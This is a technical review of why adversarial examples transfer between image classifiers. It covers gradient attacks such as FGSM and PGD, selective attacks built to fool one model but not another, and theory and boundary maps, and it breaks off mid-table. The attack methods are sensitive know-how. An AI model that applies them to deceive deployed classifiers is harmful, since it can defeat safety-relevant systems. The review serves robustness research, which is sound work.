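# Why adversarial attacks transfer between models, and how a sample can be made to fool only one of them

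## Adversarial examples and what it means for one to transfer

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered in a way people barely notice but that makes a machine-learning model get it wrong. An example built against one model often fools others too, even those with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this transfer. The usual explanation is that models trained for the same task make mistakes in overlapping regions around an input, and attacks tend to end up in the overlap. Some attackers want to fool one model while another stays correct, so they try to avoid the overlap.

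Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. Their method searched for the smallest perturbation, or change to an image, that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. To test whether the result depended on the training data, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves, trained a small network on each, and built examples against the first network. These fooled the first network every time, by construction, and the second 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same size fooled the second network 2.4% of the time, so the effect was small. They then enlarged each perturbation from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping its direction. The second network now misclassified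 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size.

A search for the smallest change stops just past the first network's decision boundary, so the stretched examples lay deeper in the region that this network misclassifies. This is only an early hint that how far an example lies past the boundary matters for transfer, because a larger perturbation is more disruptive anyway, and the noise control rules out only the simplest form of that objection.

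### How an attack works

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one of $k$ labels. Since every image gets a label, $f$ divides the space of images into regions, and the surfaces between them are its decision boundaries. Most networks compute a probability for each label and return the most likely one. The loss measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ with true label $y$. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is near zero when the model gives the true label a probability near one. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts $x$ to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss grows as each pixel brightens.

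The attacker has a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed in some stated norm. Under the max norm, the usual choice, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses the common budget of $\varepsilon = 16/255$, or sixteen of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

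Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

A toy model with three input pixels computes the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ and answers "class 1" when the score is positive. The input $(0.5,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)$ belongs to class 1 and scores 0.7, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.67. To raise the loss, the attacker must lower the score, so the signs of the pixel changes are $(-,+,-)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the new input is $(0.35,\ 0.75,\ 0.25)$ and its score is $-0.2$. The probability of class 1 falls to 0.45, so the model answers wrongly. The score fell by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15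 \times 6 = 0.9$. That sum grows with the number of pixels, and Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why invisible changes are enough to fool a model. With 784 pixels and the same average absolute weight, an $\varepsilon$ below 0.001 would lower the score by the same amount.

For a linear model like this one, a single step is the worst that the budget permits. The loss of a deep network bends, so the gradient at the starting point is only a rough guide to what lies further off. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputed the gradient at each:

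$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_t,y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Clipping moves any pixel that has gone outside the budget back to its edge. This iterated attack is called I-FGSM. In the toy model, three steps of 0.05 end at the same point as one step of 0.15, because the gradient of a linear score never changes sign. In a deep network the signs can change between steps, so the final sample can depend on the steps taken. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test of robustness, and its experiments start PGD from random points inside the budget.

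All of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong label and takes steps that lower the loss for that label. Kurakin and colleagues picked the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, to get more interesting mistakes than confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Targeted attacks are slower, and the 2026 benchmark allows them 300 steps, compared with ten for untargeted attacks.

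### Source models, test models and a confusing word

The source model is the one whose gradients the attacker uses. A test model receives the example only after it is built. Suppose a second toy model has the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 - x_3 + 1.7$. It classifies the original input correctly, with a score of 0.5, but misclassifies the altered input, with a score of $-0.1$. The example has transferred even though the third weight has opposite signs in the two models, because the other two weights have matching signs and that is enough to make the score negative.

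The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples built on a source model that also fool a test model. Published rates should be read with care, because many papers call every output of an attack an adversarial example, whether or not it fooled any model. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM fooled its own source model on only 49.2% of images, and the rates for the other models still include the images on which it failed. A transfer rate is also an average, and Katzir and Elovici (2021) object in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that an attacker who can't risk a failure needs to know whether a particular example will work. They argue that this is practically impossible to predict without the test model's weights.

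This report sorts attackers into three levels by how much they know about the target model. A white-box attacker has the weights. A grey-box attacker knows the training recipe but not the weights, and can train copies by the same recipe. A black-box attacker can only send queries, or knows nothing at all. The literature does not always use these terms this way. Katzir and Elovici call their strongest attacker "black-box" although it knows the architecture, the training algorithm and the training set, which makes it grey-box here. An attacker also does not need a faithful copy of the target model. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes attackers who train a substitute on a small dataset of their own and then evade common classifiers with high probability.

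A selective attack is meant to fool one model (the attacked model) while another (the protected model) still answers correctly. This is possible with the toy models if the attacker moves the second pixel by 0.08 instead of 0.15 and keeps the other two changes. The first model's score is then $-0.06$, which is still wrong, and the second model's is $0.11$, which is right. Both samples are within the same budget, so whether the example transfers depends on which perturbation within that budget the attacker chooses.

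The word "target" has two meanings in this research. Papers on transfer, such as Katzir and Elovici's or *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), use it for the unseen model on which the attacker tries the finished example. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, use it for the model that a selective attack should fool, and in their white-box setting the attacker has that model's gradients. A reader who applies the first meaning to the second paper will mistake a source model for a test model. From here on, "test model" means the unseen model, "attacked model" means the model to be fooled in a selective attack, and "targeted" refers only to a chosen label.

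### Regions and their centres

Fix a model $f$, an input $x$ with true label $y$, and a budget $\varepsilon$. The adversarial region is the set of points within the budget that the model misclassifies:

$$A_f(x) = \{\,x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') \ne y\,\}.$$

An example transfers from $f$ to $g$ when it lies in both $A_f(x)$ and $A_g(x)$. *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024) uses the term more loosely, for networks that remove noise from images. These networks don't predict labels, so the region contains the perturbations that spoil the output.

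Adversarial examples fill whole regions of input space, though this was not obvious at first. Szegedy and colleagues wrote of "pockets" and suggested that adversarial examples might be spread like the rational numbers among the reals, close to every image but almost never hit by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved a digit image along the gradient-sign direction and found that the model gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. They plotted only one line through a very large space, but points scattered like the rationals would not form unbroken stretches even along one line.

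Writers use "the centre" of a region, loosely a point deep inside it, to mean at least three things.

In one sense, the centre of a region is a local maximum of the loss, where an attack stops, and a region has many of these. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found many maxima with almost equal loss. They were about as far apart as random points in the box and lay in nearly perpendicular directions. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss was lower in the middle but still well above its value at a random point.

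The centre can also be the mean of several successful attacks. In *Adversarial Example Soups*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) average ten versions of an adversarial image, made with slightly different settings or in repeated runs, and report that the average transfers better than the best single version. They believe that the versions lie in one basin of the loss because the versions have nearly equal losses and success rates. That inference is weak, because Mądry and colleagues found nearly equal losses at maxima far apart. Runs that start from the same image with almost the same settings may well still end close together, and the gain from averaging does not depend on the explanation.

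The third meaning is a peak of data density, a region where natural examples of some class are concentrated. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) measures density by the samples of a class near a given point, and argues that models agree more where density is high, so a perturbation towards such a region should transfer. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) considers the distribution the image came from, and hypothesizes that transfer improves as the image moves away from it. A density peak is a property of the data, not of any model, and may lie far outside the perturbation budget.

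Flatness is how little the loss changes when the sample moves slightly. A sample can have a very high loss that still drops sharply after a small move.

### Three claims

The geometric account of transfer is really three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The first is that the adversarial regions of different models overlap. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists this among the standard explanations of transfer. As Katzir and Elovici point out, an example transfers exactly when it has also crossed a decision boundary of the test model, so a single transferred example proves that two regions overlap somewhere. The more substantive claim is that the overlap is much larger than it would be between unrelated regions of the same size, and that it persists across model designs and training sets.

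The second is that attack updates move the sample into the overlap. This does not follow from the first, because the attacker follows only the source model's gradient, which may lead, and evidently sometimes does, deep into a part of the region that no other model shares. In the 2026 benchmark, with ResNet-50 as the source, ten-step I-FGSM fooled the source on 99.6% of images and VGG-16 on 36.5%. Plain FGSM was much weaker against the source but fooled VGG-16 on 54.6%. Transfer also depends on the models. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), plain PGD transfers weakly between ordinary networks and better between networks trained to resist attack. So the second claim cannot hold for every attack, and anyone who makes it has to explain which updates lead into the overlap and why.

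The third claim is that moving a sample out of a model's region stops transfer to that model. Selective attacks rely on this, and the 2020 paper on them does it by subtracting the protected model's loss in the attack's objective. When the attacker has the model's weights, the claim is true by definition, because the model answers correctly outside its region. It remains open whether the attacked model's region has enough room outside the protected model's, and whether a sample that avoids a copy's region also avoids the original's.

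## Theory: why the adversarial regions of two models should overlap

Two models can each misclassify points near an image without misclassifying the same points. Even an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and in a space with that many dimensions two adversarial regions could easily be separate, so a large overlap needs an explanation.

### Models that learn similar weights

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the overlap to networks behaving almost linearly. In a linear model, as in the earlier toy example, many small input changes, each matching the sign of its weight, add up to a large change in the score. The same perturbation changes a second linear model's score by the dot product of the perturbation and that model's weights. If the two models have similar weights, most of the small changes add up in the second model too.

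Two linear classifiers are enough to show how this depends on the angle between them. Suppose that their weight vectors have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, and that both classify some input correctly with a margin of 1, meaning that each decision boundary is a distance of 1 away. (Distances in this example are straight-line distances, not the max norm.) The attacker steps a distance $\varepsilon$ straight towards the first boundary, which leaves

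$$\text{first margin} = 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \text{second margin} = 1-\varepsilon\cos\theta.$$

The first classifier fails once $\varepsilon$ passes 1, whatever the angle. The second fails past 1.15 at 30° and past 5.8 at 80°, and at 90° it never fails. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so the second fails past 2, and an attack that stops just beyond the first boundary must be made about twice as large to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they enlarged their minimal perturbations.

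The overlap begins closer to the input than you would expect from these numbers. The shortest step that fools both classifiers runs midway between the two attack directions and has length $1/\cos(\theta/2)$, which is 1.15 at 60° and 1.41 at 90°. So at 90° an attacker with a budget of 1.5 could fool both classifiers, but would never do so by following the first one's gradient.

Two weight vectors are unlikely to have a small angle between them by chance. Two random directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/28 in absolute value, so even with a favourable sign, the second classifier would need a step about 28 times as long as the first classifier does. For attacks to transfer within a small perturbation budget, training has to make the weight vectors point in similar directions.

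Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier one would learn from the same training set, and that this classifier comes out much the same from different subsets of the data. That would also explain why models fooled by the same example often agree on the wrong label. To test the idea, they built examples on a deep network and showed them to two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is linear, and an RBF network, whose units respond only near particular points. When the deep network and the shallow model were both wrong, the softmax classifier chose the deep network's label 84.6% of the time and the RBF network chose it 54.3% of the time.

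The gap supports the idea, though less strongly than the 84.6% first seems to. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give about 11% agreement, yet even the RBF network reached 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that the RBF network is partly linear too, but some digits may also be easy to confuse. They claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

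*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear explanation as generally accepted, but later measurements contradicted one of its assumptions. Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ and make the network exactly linear within each of many small pieces of the input space. If networks were as linear as the explanation assumes, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie in different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This is a problem for the claim that networks are linear near an image, but less so for the explanation of transfer, because a count of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes from one to the next. A perturbation can cross many pieces with nearly the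 same slope and still raise the loss of both models.

### Directions that provably transfer

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) replaced the guess about similar weights with theorems. It defines a direction as adversarial for a classifier at a point if the classifier labels that point correctly but changes its answer when the point is moved far enough in that direction, with no limit on the distance.

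If a linear classifier can perfectly separate the training points $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the max-margin classifier, with weight vector $w^*$, is the one that does so with the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest points. Charles and colleagues prove that, for every linear classifier that gets all the training points right, moving any training point $x$ with label $y$ in the direction $-y\,w^*$ eventually changes the classifier's answer.

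The proof is short. A standard result gives $w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i = 0$. A classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$ that gets every point right has $y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) > 0$ for all $i$, and therefore

$$w\cdot w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) > 0.$$

The offset can enter the second sum because its contributions cancel. In terms of the two-classifier example, the weight vector of every classifier that fits the data is less than 90° from $w^*$. Two of these vectors can still be more than 90° apart if they lie on either side of $w^*$, and then an attack along one classifier's weight vector never fools the other. Charles and colleagues draw such a pair and note that "not all adversarial directions transfer".

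The step can be long. If $w^*$ has length 1, any step longer than the widest possible margin makes each of these classifiers fail on at least one training point. For the other points, the step length that guarantees failure grows in proportion to their distance from the classifier's boundary, so a point ten times as far away as the nearest training point may need a step ten times as long.

A second theorem drops the requirement that both classifiers fit the same data perfectly. Two linear classifiers without offsets are trained independently, each on $n$ points from the same distribution. The theorem assumes that the inputs have length at most $R$ and the weight vectors length at most $B$, and that each classifier gets at least a share $1-\rho$ of its own training points right with a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. Then, with probability at least $1 - 4/n^2$, one shared direction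 (with the sign set by the label) is adversarial for both classifiers on at least

$$(1-2\rho)\,n - 2BR\sqrt{n} - 4\sqrt{n\ln n}$$

points from each training set. With 10,000 points, $\rho = 0.05$ and $BR = 5$, that comes to about 6,800 points. With $BR = 50$ it is negative, and the guarantee is empty. Charles and colleagues prove similar results for linear classifiers with more than two classes.

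They also cover two-class ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights. The set of inputs that such a network labels $-1$ is convex, so a straight line that leaves the set never re-enters it. If $x_\alpha$ and $x_\beta$ are training points from classes $-1$ and $+1$, moving from $x_\alpha$ in the direction $x_\beta - x_\alpha$ eventually leaves the set. By convexity, moving far enough in the same direction from any other point in the set also leaves it. This holds for every network of this kind that fits the data. But the result is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, so the perturbed input may be an ordinary image of the other class rather than an adversarial example. For instance, adding all of $x_\beta - x_\alpha$ to $x_\alpha$ gives $x_\beta$, a real image that the network correctly labels $+1$.

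The theorems prove that shared directions exist for simple models, but not that most attacks find one. An attacker follows the source model's gradient, which may not point along $w^*$, and must keep the perturbation within the budget.

Transfer can also be one-way. The ReLU direction fools every linear classifier that separates the same data, but $w^*$ may not fool a ReLU network. For example, if $(-1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are in class $+1$ and $(0,-1)$ is in class $-1$, then $w^*$ points straight up. A ReLU network can classify all three points correctly by computing $|x_1|$ as the sum of two ReLU units and predicting $+1$ when it exceeds 0.5. Moving $(0,-1)$ upwards doesn't change $x_1$, so this network still predicts $-1$.

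Charles and colleagues found the same asymmetry on MNIST. They trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear classifiers, each on 10,000 random training images, and built adversarial examples on all of them with perturbation budgets up to 0.4. Examples often transferred between classifiers of the same kind. Those built on networks also fooled linear classifiers much more than random noise did, but those built on linear classifiers fooled networks only slightly more than noise. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep networks resemble a shared linear classifier, because an attack on that classifier should then work on the networks. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a deep network with shallow models but built examples only on the deep one, so their comparison did not test transfer in the other direction.

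### Features that people cannot see

If shared training data produces shared directions, something in the data must be responsible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it is patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

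$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test for every $\gamma$, even zero, is a non-robust feature. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network learns non-robust features as readily as robust ones such as ears or tails. Two networks trained on samples from the same distribution are likely to rely on many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools both networks.

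To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues gave each image in a training set a new label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label. A perturbed photo of a dog might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal images with their correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

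| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, same new label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that guessed on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. Only the perturbations reliably linked these images to their new labels, so they must contain something that helps to classify normal images. With random labels, the attack might also nudge visible features slightly towards the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement showing that this leak accounts for a small amount of accuracy. The last row rules out the leak as the main cause. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call normal dogs cats and lose accuracy, yet the network trained on this kind of relabelling still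 reached 43.7%.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network designs on images that had been perturbed against a ResNet-50, with all images in a class given the same new label. The better a design learned from these images, the more often adversarial examples built on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same design. This would be expected if transfer came from shared non-robust features. But five designs make a small sample, and designs that resemble a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons. Nakkiran's work provides a second check. He designed perturbations not to transfer, and a network could not learn a good classifier from them.

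Later work disputes how much of the problem such features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts that they account well for transfer, but examines them beyond supervised learning, including in self-supervised learning, where a network trains without labels. This dispute matters little for transfer between ordinary classifiers, because it is enough that both models use the same patterns, whether or not those patterns count as features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies a group it calls adversarial bugs, which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and do not directly use features of the data. Such an example has no obvious reason to fool a second model, so the overlap between the two models' adversarial regions may be only partial.

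If shared data causes the overlap, the overlap should be missing inside the networks, because two image classifiers receive the same pixels but each develops its own internal code for them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared perturbations of the input with perturbations of the numbers inside the network. One input perturbation, built to work on many images at once, succeeded about as often on new classifiers as on its source models, or slightly less often. Perturbations of the internal layers did much worse on new classifiers. Among these, perturbations of the first layer, where the codes have had the least chance to diverge, transferred best.

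### Similar gradients and smooth losses

*TRS* (2021) derives lower and upper bounds on the transfer rate for deep networks, a rate that neither the features account nor the theorems on directions give. The bounds use two properties of the models, gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of two models $F$ and $G$ at the same input. Its largest and smallest values over all inputs and labels are $\overline{S}$ and $\underline{S}$. A model is $\beta$-smooth if moving the input a distance $d$ changes its loss gradient by at most $\beta d$, so a linear loss has $\beta = 0$ and a sharply curved one has a large $\beta$.

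The upper bound applies to a targeted attack with a straight-line budget $\varepsilon$. If no loss gradient is longer than $B$, and $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the denominator positive, the probability that the attack transfers is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on normal data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack. The proof uses the fact that no perturbation can align fully with two gradients that point in different directions. For gradients at an angle $\theta$, the square root equals $\cos(\theta/2)$, which is also the factor that set the distance to the overlap in the two-classifier example.

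In an invented example, the two average losses sum to 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 5$ and $\varepsilon B = 2.4$. With linear losses, the bound is 50% if the gradients are identical and 11% if they are always at right angles. But if the losses bend enough to make $\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.8$, the bound rises to 97% even with gradients at right angles. Gradients that differ at the original image therefore offer little protection when they can turn towards each other within the budget.

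The lower bound is

$$(1-\alpha)-(\eta_F+\eta_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)+c_F(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{c_G+\varepsilon}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attack's failure rate on the source model $F$ and $\eta_F$ and $\eta_G$ are the models' error rates on normal data. The terms $c_F$ and $c_G$ compare changes in each model's loss with the length of its gradient. The *TRS* paper condenses all this to $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$ with positive constants $C$ and $k$, so that the guaranteed amount of transfer rises with gradient similarity.

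The lower bound is too loose to predict a transfer rate. Suppose that $F$ and $G$ are the same model, that it makes no errors, and that the attack never fails. Transfer is then certain, but the bound reduces to $(c_G-c_F)/(c_G+\varepsilon)$. This is zero or less whenever the denominator is positive, because $c_F$ is the maximum over inputs of the loss change plus $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, while $c_G$ is the minimum of the loss change minus the same amount. The upper bound is also weak, because a single input at which the two gradients align makes $\overline{S}$ equal to 1. The bounds still give a reason to study gradient similarity and smoothness together.

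The *TRS* paper tested this by training ensembles, groups of models that answer jointly, so that attacks would not transfer from one member to another. For each pair of members, the training loss includes the absolute cosine similarity of their gradients and, as a proxy for smoothness, the greatest gradient length found near each training image. Under a 50-step PGD attack on the whole ensemble at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the full method classified 50.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy was 0% without the smoothness term and 15.7% when the loss penalised gradient length only at the training images themselves.

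These figures measure robustness. The paper measured transfer between members separately and found that it was low, although attacks still fooled the members they were built on. An earlier method that penalised gradient similarity without enforcing smoothness did not achieve low transfer. The comparison supports the theory, but shorter gradients also make a model harder to fool by any small perturbation. The smoothness term contributed slightly more to the ensemble's robustness than the similarity term, so some of the drop in transfer is probably due to ordinary robustness.

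*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) bounds transfer by the distance between the models' weights and the distance between their data distributions. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model, each on their own data. Attack success fell sharply as the weights moved apart, and the loss of transfer grew with the difference in class proportions (rank correlations above 0.4 on one dataset and 0.5 on the other). Weight distance is a sensible measure here because the participants' models have a common origin. Networks trained from scratch can have very different weights and still compute similar functions, so the result may not apply to them. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* instead splits the risk that an attack fails on unseen models into the risk on the attacker's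 own models and a transfer gap. This bound is most useful for building stronger attacks.

### The probabilistic version

An adversarial region has a hard edge, and every point inside it counts equally. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, use a probability distribution instead, building on a 2024 proposal. For an original image $x_0$ and a wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants, adversarial examples follow

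$$p_{\text{adv}}(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{vic}}(x)\,p_{\text{dis}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{vic}}(x) \propto e^{-c\,L(x,t)}, \qquad p_{\text{dis}}(x) \propto e^{-D(x_0,x)}.$$

The victim distribution $p_{\text{vic}}$ is high where the attacked model readily assigns the label $t$. The distance distribution $p_{\text{dis}}$ is high near the original image, with distance measured by $D$. The constant $c$ sets the weight of fooling the model relative to staying close to the original. Because the two distributions are multiplied, examples concentrate where both are high. The formula comes from adding random noise to the steps of an ordinary gradient attack. This procedure, called Langevin dynamics, produces samples from the combined distribution in the long run.

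For the two classifiers at 60°, let $p_{\text{dis}}$ be a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, and treat the first classifier's loss as linear. With $c = 8$, the adversarial distribution is a bell curve of the same width, with its peak a distance of 2 along the attack direction. About 98% of samples fool the first classifier and half fool the second. Transfer is now a matter of degree, with even odds when the peak is at the earlier exact threshold, $\varepsilon = 2$. Doubling $c$ moves the peak out to 4, and about 98% of samples then fool the second classifier as well.

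An example transfers only if it falls where the victim distributions of both models and the distance distribution are all reasonably high. The formula does not explain why two victim distributions should be high in the same places. For robust classifiers, a finding that Zhang and colleagues mention helps explain it. These classifiers can generate good images of a class, so their victim distributions concentrate on inputs that really look like that class. The victim distributions of two robust classifiers would then tend to overlap, which fits the stronger transfer that *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reported between networks trained to resist attack.

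Zhang and colleagues' own method increases the overlap between the distance distribution and the attacked model's victim distribution. They widen the distance distribution to cover a concept, such as a particular corgi in many poses and settings, instead of one image. They prove that this widening brings it closer to the victim distribution, as long as the victim's samples are on average farther from the centre of the concept than the concept's own samples are. The attacked model becomes easier to fool, but a second model's victim distribution does not necessarily get any closer, and they describe the method's transferability as relatively low. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) instead trains a model to push its victim distribution away from the distance distribution. The paper proves that a measure of this separation gives a lower bound on probabilistic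 robustness, roughly the chance that a model handles a random nearby input correctly, and reports consistent improvements in that robustness. Its objective also involves only one model at a time.

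## Maps of the regions around real inputs

In theory, models trained on the same data should share some adversarial directions. Researchers check this on real networks by picking an image and mapping how several models label the points around it.

### How to draw a slice

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a map can show only a thin slice of the space around it. To draw one, choose an image $x$ and two perpendicular directions $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, each of length 1. Every point $(u,v)$ on the map stands for the image

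$$x + u\,\delta_1 + v\,\delta_2,$$

and its colour shows the label that the model gives to that image. Comparing the same slice for several models shows where they make mistakes together.

A map drawn along two random directions would be useless. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) shows that projecting the gradient onto a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space keeps only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length. For a two-dimensional slice around an image of this size, that is about 0.4%. If the model were linear, its boundary would be about 270 times as far away in this slice as along the gradient, and the map would be a single colour. Maps therefore usually use an attack direction for one axis and a random direction for the other.

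The map shows one direction chosen because it is adversarial and one that represents all the others. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead draws a new random subspace for each image, runs PGD inside it, and measures how often the attack succeeds for each number of dimensions. This gives an average over subspaces but doesn't show the shape of any region.

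One point in a slice that both models misclassify is enough to prove that their adversarial regions overlap. Patches that look separate in the slice may still join up outside it, so a slice can't prove that regions are separate.

### Aligned boundaries, perpendicular gradients

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. It compared the models' gradients on 100 images that all five classified correctly. Gradients from different models were nearly perpendicular, with cosines close to 0.

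They then drew a slice for each of the five models around a photo of an anemone fish, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. Each model labels the points in an area around the original photo correctly, and the edges of the five areas line up well. All the models make mistakes after a much smaller change along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. The three ResNets give the same first wrong label, "orange", though their labels differ further out. No model gives more than 21 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels anywhere in its slice, which helps to explain why single-step attacks rarely produce a label chosen in advance.

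This is hard to explain with a purely linear account, because in the earlier two-classifier example, an attack along one classifier's weight vector never fools the other if their weights are perpendicular. Liu and colleagues conclude that the shared-weights explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues had tested on small datasets, does not hold for ImageNet models.

Curved scores can resolve the puzzle. Suppose that two models answer correctly when these scores are positive:

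$$s_1 = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 + 0.1\,x_1, \qquad s_2 = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2 + 0.1\,x_2.$$

At the input $(0,0)$, the two models' gradients are perpendicular: $(0.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$. If an attacker moves against the first gradient, to the left, the first model fails after a distance of 0.95 and the second after 1. The gradients describe only the small slope at the starting point, while the shared squared terms determine where the boundaries are. Moving right also makes the first model fail, after a distance of 1.05, even though its score rises at first.

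Liu and colleagues saw something similar on their maps. Moving against the attack direction should make the true label more likely, yet it also reached the boundary much sooner than moving in a random direction did. They attribute this to the gradient changing direction as the perturbation grows. Real boundaries are closest along the gradient, which the toy models don't capture because their boundaries are about equally far away in every direction. Curvature could explain that as well only if different networks bend most sharply along some of the same directions. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether they do, and their published boundary maps are of a single image.

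### Counting shared directions

A slice contains at most two perpendicular attack directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues investigated how many such directions exist in the whole input space, and how many of them also work on a second model.

Their method starts from the loss gradient $g$ at an image. Suppose that the model fails once its loss has risen by $\gamma$, and that the attacker may move a straight-line distance $\varepsilon$. If the loss is roughly linear, a perturbation succeeds when its cosine with the gradient is at least

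$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}.$$

The squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. Each successful direction has a squared cosine of at least $\alpha^2$, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ directions can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that arranging the directions evenly around the gradient achieves this number, rounded down, unless it exceeds the number of pixels. Since the right $\gamma$ is unknown, they tried several values for each image and kept the set with the most perturbations that actually fooled the source model.

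They did this on MNIST for two pairs of networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, with perturbations of length up to 5. They also drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span.

| | Fully connected pair | Convolutional pair |
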